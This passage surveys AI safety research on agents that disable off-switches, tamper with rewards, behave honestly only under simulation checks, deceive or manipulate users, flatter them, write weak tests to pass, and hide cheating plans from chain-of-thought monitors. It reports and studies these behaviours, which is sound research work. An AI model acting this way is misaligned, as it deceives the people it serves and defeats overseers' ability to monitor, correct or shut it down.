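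Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in two gridworlds adapted from those of Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it disables its off-switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. The researchers also built a test with no grid, in which the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. The agent gets the task it did not choose 10% of the time. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

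| Algorithm | Disables off-switch? | Drinks whisky? | Choice of task and behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, would exploit both | −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes | Chooses reality, would exploit both | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No | Chooses simulation, would exploit both | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses reality, honest in simulation, exploits reality | 2.7 |

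An agent that chose reality and was always honest would average 1.8. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies beat this average by learning to behave well only in simulation. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual SARSA are arguably preferable despite their very poor scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

The drawback, as the whisky results show, is that an algorithm that ignores interruptions also ignores damage to itself. A designer can get the right behaviour in both gridworlds by treating drunkenness as part of the environment and interruptions as changes to the agent's actions, but has to know in advance which events belong in which category.

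The results also corrected an explanation from Leike and colleagues, who had suspected that SARSA and Q-learning behave differently because only SARSA learns about the policy it is currently following. Virtual SARSA also learns about its current policy, yet it behaves like Q-learning. The convergence proofs cover only algorithms that store their values in a table and keep trying every action in every state, so they don't automatically apply to large neural networks. Even in the small off-switch world, individual virtual SARSA runs switched between strategies late in training, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

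### Cutting the links to reward tampering

The CoastRunners boat exploited a badly chosen objective, but it did not interfere with how the game counted points. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that do interfere with the process that produces their reward. The 2021 post distinguishes three forms of this:

- Wireheading, in which the agent rewrites the code of its reward function. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score.
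- Feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the people who train its reward model.
- Input tampering, in which the agent manipulates the information that the reward function receives. A cleaning robot might cover its camera so that no dirt is visible.

In the diagram, each form corresponds to a path from the agent's action, through some part of the reward process, to its utility. Each proposed remedy removes an arrow from such a path.

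In current-RF optimisation, the remedy from the blog's earlier gridworld, the agent rates every plan by its current reward function. This removes the diagram's link from future reward functions to the agent's utility. But if users later correct the reward function, the agent will pursue a different goal and may undo its earlier plans. It also has no incentive to learn what a better reward function would be.

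Uninfluenceable reward learning makes the agent's utility depend on the user's true preferences, which the agent's actions cannot change. Human feedback is then only evidence about those preferences, so corrupting it doesn't increase the agent's utility. The agent has a reason to learn the preferences, but it has to infer them because nobody can observe them directly.

Model-based utility functions address the covered-camera problem. The agent evaluates the future states that its current world model predicts, instead of the inputs it will receive, so it gains nothing by fooling its own sensors. The drawbacks are the same as for current-RF optimisation, because this method also judges the future by a standard set earlier.

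Researchers had invented all three remedies without causal diagrams, but the diagrams make it easier to see what the remedies have in common and what each one assumes. If the diagram is right, the result holds no matter how capable the agent becomes. A very capable agent may still find a route to its reward that the designer left out of the diagram.

The post also extends the diagrams to several agents. In its example, a shop sets a price and a customer decides whether to buy. The customer might threaten to buy only at a discount, but the threat is empty if they want the product enough to pay full price. The multi-agent diagram lets an analyst solve the customer's decision separately and rule out the threat, which the usual game tree does not allow in this case. The researchers also released PyCID, a Python library that computes incentives and solves these games.

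### Influence as a side effect

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman challenged the redesigned recommender in *Counterfactual control incentives*. In their counterexample, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players to get them to buy expensive items. A player who loses to someone with a flashy mace may conclude that the mace is better than an ordinary longsword, although the two are equally good. The designer tries to prevent this manipulation by rewarding the system for what the player would have bought if they had kept their original opinion of the weapons.

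Losing to a mace also teaches the player how to use one. In the system's data, every player who thinks more highly of the mace has also learned to use it. To calculate its new reward, the system has to predict what a player with the new knowledge but the old opinion would buy, and it has never seen such a player. If it learns that opinions drive purchases, the redesign works. But it could fit the same data equally well by learning that knowledge drives purchases. It would then predict that the player buys the mace anyway, and keep choosing opponents with maces. An analyst watching the maze in which grass always meant left has the same problem, because the combination that would distinguish the two explanations never occurs.

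More data might include a few of the missing cases, but the people in them could be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then base its treatment of every player on this one artist.

The 2020 paper had already warned that removing an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy. In their reply to the critique, the researchers agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect even when it has no control incentive on it. By then they had renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive", to make clear that it covers only influence that helps the agent reach its objective. A commenter then objected that the problem is worse than side effects, because the agent can learn to act exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on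 purpose. The researchers accepted that there might be "some interesting subtleties". The new name makes the claim more accurate, but the redesigned agent may still influence the variable.

The redesign can still do some good, as another commenter showed. Suppose a site suggests five posts in a row, and a user stops at the first one they don't click. They click on each cat post with probability 50%. They have a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but anyone who reads it becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. An ordinary click-maximiser therefore shows pandas, while the redesigned one leaves the change of opinion out of its calculation and shows cats.

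Carey's thesis adds a concept for side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. This is possible whenever the variable and a utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no path connects the two. The redesigned recommender therefore has a possible impact incentive on users' opinions but no instrumental control incentive. The graphical criterion covers what Armstrong and Gorman were worried about, but it rules out very little because almost anything the agent can affect meets it.

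A designer could penalise the recommender for moving opinions away from the baseline. As Carey points out, this creates a new instrumental control incentive, because the system now gains by holding opinions in place. That may be desirable if other people's posts might push users towards extremism, but less so if users would otherwise discover new interests for themselves.

### Deciding what counts as the agent

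All of these results depend on the diagram being right. Carey gives an example from Paul Christiano in which one Q-learning system has two reasonable diagrams. If the utility is the reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If the utility is the system's own estimate of the reward, which it calculates from the current state and action, the agent's influence on the next state is only a side effect. The system and any harm it does are the same under both diagrams.

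In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to make the choice of what to model as an agent more rigorous. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A finished thermostat does not qualify, because it would not rewire itself if heating made rooms colder, although its designer would wire it differently. From this definition they derive an algorithm for finding agents in experimental data and methods for translating between causal models and influence diagrams.

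*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on this work but finds several weaknesses in it. The algorithm needs a model with extra variables for the mechanisms behind ordinary ones, and it can find an agent in one version of a model but not in another that is essentially the same. It also assumes that some variables represent utilities and gives only a yes-or-no answer. The 2024 paper instead measures goal-directedness on a continuous scale, by how well the assumption that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour.

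Much of the later research came from a working group that Carey and Everitt founded in late 2020, according to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In 2023 they studied shutdown and proved that a system cannot harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. A developer would still have to build a system with those properties. Carey's thesis, which includes the result, contains worked examples but no experiments on AI systems.

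Researchers have also applied the method to language models, mainly through work on intent. A 2023 paper by Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors, listed among the Causal Incentives Working Group's publications, defines deception formally and illustrates the definition with experiments on RL agents and language models. A 2024 paper by Ward and others connects intent with a behavioural test that researchers can apply to large language models. The test checks whether a system would act differently if a certain outcome were guaranteed anyway. Drawing everything that a chatbot's answers might affect would be very hard, but this test requires only one outcome and a way to vary what the chatbot believes about it. If a chatbot flatters a customer, for instance, a researcher could tell it that the customer has already paid. If the flattery stops, the sale was probably the reason for it.

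## The case for aligning systems that only produce text

A chatbot can flatter a customer into buying something using only words. In March 2021 Kenton and colleagues argued that safety researchers had paid too little attention to systems like this. They used "language agent" for a machine learning system whose only action is to output natural language text, and "delegate agent" for one that acts in the world on a person's behalf. The cleaning robot that covers its camera and the boat in the lagoon are both delegate agents.

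### Why text, and why in 2021

Most earlier safety research assumed a delegate agent. In a 2016 paper on safety problems, Dario Amodei and co-authors thought that systems that only speak or make recommendations had relatively little potential to cause harm. An exception was a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on "oracles", AIs of at least human intelligence that can only answer questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Kenton and colleagues dropped the assumption of human-level intelligence, so they could also write about systems that already existed.

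The main example of progress in language models was GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of web text and could then pick up many new tasks from a few examples. Kenton and colleagues took this progress as a reason to expect capable language agents sooner than people had thought. Companies can also release software faster than they can release robots, which leaves less time to find faults.

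The paper also gives two reasons why language agents may be easier to make safe. A system that can only write has fewer ways to do damage, although a very capable one might persuade its guards to give it internet access or a robot body. A language agent can also explain itself in words, which people should find easier to follow than a robot's movements. But it needs an incentive to give true explanations, and training doesn't automatically provide one.

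The paper covers only accidental harm caused by a designer's mistake. It does not cover people who use a language model to defraud or mislead others, so some later experiments provide only limited evidence about its claims.

### Where the designer's mistake can be

Language models learn from text that nobody has checked in full. GPT-3's developers filtered their web data with a classifier that favoured pages resembling a curated collection, but there was evidence that the curated collection was also biased. Kenton and colleagues also expected that text written by models would soon end up in the training data for later models. A model trained on such text could become more confident in what earlier models had written, including their mistakes.

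The training process can cause problems even if the data is fine. Suppose a system answers questions about the future and earns reward when its answers come true. If people act on the answers, the system can earn more reward by making self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may start a bank run that causes the failure.

The third kind of mistake concerns distributional shift, where a system encounters situations unlike its training and the designer has not specified what it should do. When someone asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, it answered that they were "the ideas of a sleep furiously". Another user got better replies by first showing GPT-3 examples of how to respond to nonsense, but it still answered many nonsense questions with more nonsense.

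### Deception without intent

For their definition of deception, Kenton and colleagues adapted one that the biologists Searcy and Nowicki had written for animal signals. An agent deceives a person if:

1. the person registers something, Y, from the agent, which may include the agent's silence;
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the agent, and that would be appropriate if Y meant that X is true;
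3. X is not true.

The clause about silence is new. Searcy and Nowicki left it out because biologists mostly study signals between animals with no reason to cooperate, such as rivals. People expect an AI system to cooperate with them, so an insurance chatbot that doesn't mention an important exclusion can deceive a customer who assumes from its silence that there is none.

In the definition of deception, "benefit" means a higher reward, a lower training loss, or progress towards whatever goal the agent has learned. Requiring a benefit separates deception from error. Designers can't prevent every error, but they may be able to remove the incentive to deceive, because they control what the agent gains from. The definition doesn't mention intent because it is hard to tell whether an AI system has any.

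A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings makes an error if it gets a date wrong and gains nothing from the mistake. If it praises a bad business plan and the founder gives it top marks, it has deceived the founder, because top marks would be appropriate if the plan were good. White lies can also count as deception, because the definition has no exception for falsehoods that help the listener. A chatbot that tells a nervous speaker that a mediocre speech was excellent deceives the speaker if it gets a better rating for saying so. If the rating stays the same, the chatbot gains nothing, so the white lie is only an error under the definition. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss this consequence.

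Popular myths are harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot has picked up a myth from the web, and users who believe the myth rate the chatbot highly for repeating it. This meets every clause of the definition, although it looks like an honest mistake that happens to be rewarded.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Francis Rhys Ward, Everitt and two co-authors, proposed a definition of deception that does require intent. An agent deceives a target about a claim if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the agent does not believe it. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. A chatbot that relies on the myth in this way believes it, so it does not deceive anyone by repeating it.

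*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It defends or retreats, and an enemy who sees this decides whether to attack. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army.

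If the army always defends, the enemy does best to hold back when it sees a defence, since that will be the right choice 90% of the time. A weak army that bluffs therefore gets 2 points, while one that retreats is open to attack and gets 1. If the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak army would retreat and get 3 points, which shows that the bluff was intended to prevent an attack. The bluff is deception under the 2021 definition as well.

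Because Ward's definition refers only to behaviour, a program can check whether a policy is deceptive. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that rejects deceptive policies during training, and their agents learned the best honest policy in both games they tried. The program checks every possible situation, which is feasible in games this small but probably not in a conversation.

Later surveys mostly leave intent out of the definition of deception. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive only if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also omits intent, but acknowledges that this makes the term broader than its everyday meaning and that falsity is hard to determine in practice. Another survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), returns to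 animal signalling and again requires that the deception benefit the system.

Kenton and colleagues discussed one remedy, debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The method assumes that lies are harder to tell than to refute. They admitted that debate also rewards being convincing, and that a simple lie can be more convincing than a complicated truth. DeepMind still works on debate. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a version for cases where a dishonest debater hides a flaw among many hard subproblems. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, without finding the flaw. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, but its own obfuscation prevents it from doing so.

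### Manipulation, defined broadly

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so Kenton and colleagues combined three accounts. An agent manipulates a person if the person's response benefits the agent and results from at least one of the following: something bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person acquired a faulty mental state (such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion), or the agent will penalize the person for not complying. Examples include guilt-tripping and threatening to end the conversation. Again, the definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

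The wrong date is not manipulation, because the agent gains nothing from it. The white lie about the speech is manipulation if it improves the rating, since it leaves the speaker with a false belief. Flattery can be manipulative even when every word is true, as long as the charm produces the rating. Covering true flattery is probably the most useful thing the second definition adds, because a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it.

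The paper acknowledges that its definition of manipulation may be too broad. It could cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, jokes that briefly mislead the listener, and stories with plot twists. The researchers preferred to know about all such behaviour and decide afterwards what to prevent. That is reasonable for a first look, but a count of manipulative replies would be hard to interpret if it included jokes.

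Laura Weidinger, one of the 2021 authors, later worked on a narrower version. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation and coercion as separate. The word "deliberately" seems to bring intent back in, but the researchers count eight kinds of cue in the model's text, such as appeals to fear and false urgency.

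### Harmful content and objective gaming

The paper deals more briefly with two other problems. One is harmful content, which includes discriminatory language, dangerous information and bad advice. When a group of doctors tried GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, it answered a question about suicide by recommending it, though nobody had intended it to.

Objective gaming means scoring well on the stated objective by exploiting its flaws, without tampering with how it is computed. In a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and others, a model learned to summarise texts using a reward model built from human judgements. With enough training, its summaries scored highly on the reward model, but people rated them poorly. In a 2017 experiment, agents trained to negotiate with copies of themselves developed a language that worked but no human could understand, because they were rewarded only for successful deals.

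### What later experiments measured

In 2021 most of the evidence for these problems came from delegate agents or a few anecdotes. There is now much more evidence on language models, though little of it fits the paper's definitions exactly.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They gave models multiple-choice questions and added that the user preferred a certain wrong answer. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, avoided sycophancy 49% of the time. When the researchers replaced its internal activations on these prompts with those from the same questions without the hint, the figure rose to 86%. They also trained models to ignore such hints by reproducing either the answers or the internal activations that the same questions produced without a hint.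 The two training methods worked about equally well against sycophancy.

This is not yet deception in the 2021 sense, because no person relied on the answers and the researchers did not measure whether agreeing with the user earned the model any reward. Other apparent misbehaviour has had innocent causes. Shah and Farquhar report that their team investigated what looked like self-preservation in a model and traced it to ambiguous instructions. They also think it would be very hard to build an evaluation that a deceptive model could not fool.

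The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI models with human persuaders in text chats. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than randomly chosen laypeople did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

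The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. But among people surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

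These results count against the older view that a system can do little harm by talking, but they don't show manipulation as the 2021 paper defined it. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, so the behaviour was intended, and the models received no reward for changing someone's mind. It is also unclear whether dozens of claims in quick succession inform people's deliberation or overwhelm it.

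Akbulut and colleagues studied something closer to the paper's concern. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence views on public policy, investments or health supplements. In the policy studies, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative cue when the researchers had asked for such cues. The rate was still 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. Both versions changed more minds in those studies than one-sided information cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. The 8.8% rate suggests that a model can use manipulative language without being asked to, but not that the language caused anyone's response, as the 2021 definition requires.

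The story-writing experiment by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov resembles the summarisation result. One policy's rating collapsed as it kept training against its judge, as one would expect from gaming. The experiment therefore probably meets the definition of objective gaming, although the ratings didn't come from people.

### Language agents that act

The distinction between language agents and delegate agents was never sharp because, as Kenton and colleagues pointed out, anyone could connect a model's text output to a machine. Coding agents now write and run programs, which makes them delegate agents in the paper's terms even though they still work by producing text.

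The meaning of "language agent" has changed accordingly. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term for a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, plans and observations as readable text. One example is a simulated town whose characters plan their days and revise the plans as things happen. A commenter objected that an earlier paper had used the term for something else. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents are easier to align, partly because people can read their plans. This argument extends the hope about explanations in the 2021 paper, and it depends just as much on the text matching what the system does.

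### DeepMind's safety writing after the paper

In December 2021 Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind surveyed the risks of language models, including deliberate misuse. During 2022 DeepMind advertised jobs on a team whose aims included removing deceptive behaviour that people would normally miss. That September the company presented Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained with human feedback. In the same month Google DeepMind (2022) argued that standards of truthfulness for conversational agents should depend on context, with more room for make-believe in creative writing. The 2021 definitions, which don't handle jokes and plot twists well, could benefit from a similar distinction.

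By early 2023 the alignment team expected artificial general intelligence to come from large pretrained models fine-tuned with human feedback. It worried most that flawed objectives would combine with goals that generalise badly to new situations, producing a system that seeks power and hides that it is doing so.

In 2025 the blog covered multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent sets up an exploit early and collects the reward later. A coding agent might write weak tests so that its code will pass them. The proposed remedy, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), stops later rewards from counting towards earlier steps. An overseer instead approves each step based on how useful it looks for the future, so the agent gets no extra reward for writing weak tests when its code passes them. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only ones whose value the overseer can foresee.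 In November the blog published a post on Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy work.

In April 2026 the blog covered chain of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) examines when training makes this text misleading. Suppose a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and loses some whenever a monitor sees plans to cheat in its reasoning. If cheating passes the tests, the agent can learn to cheat without writing about it. A reward for reasoning in capital letters would not cause this problem, because the agent could still write out its plan in capitals. In experiments with hidden flaws in code and with tracking coin flips, the reasoning became much harder to monitor only when the reward for the task conflicted in this way with the reward for the reasoning.

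According to Shah and Farquhar's July 2026 summary, the team now works closely with the developers of Gemini. For years it had mostly avoided Google DeepMind's current models because it considered them poor guides to future risks. The company has also added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The tests by Akbulut and colleagues contribute to the assessments.
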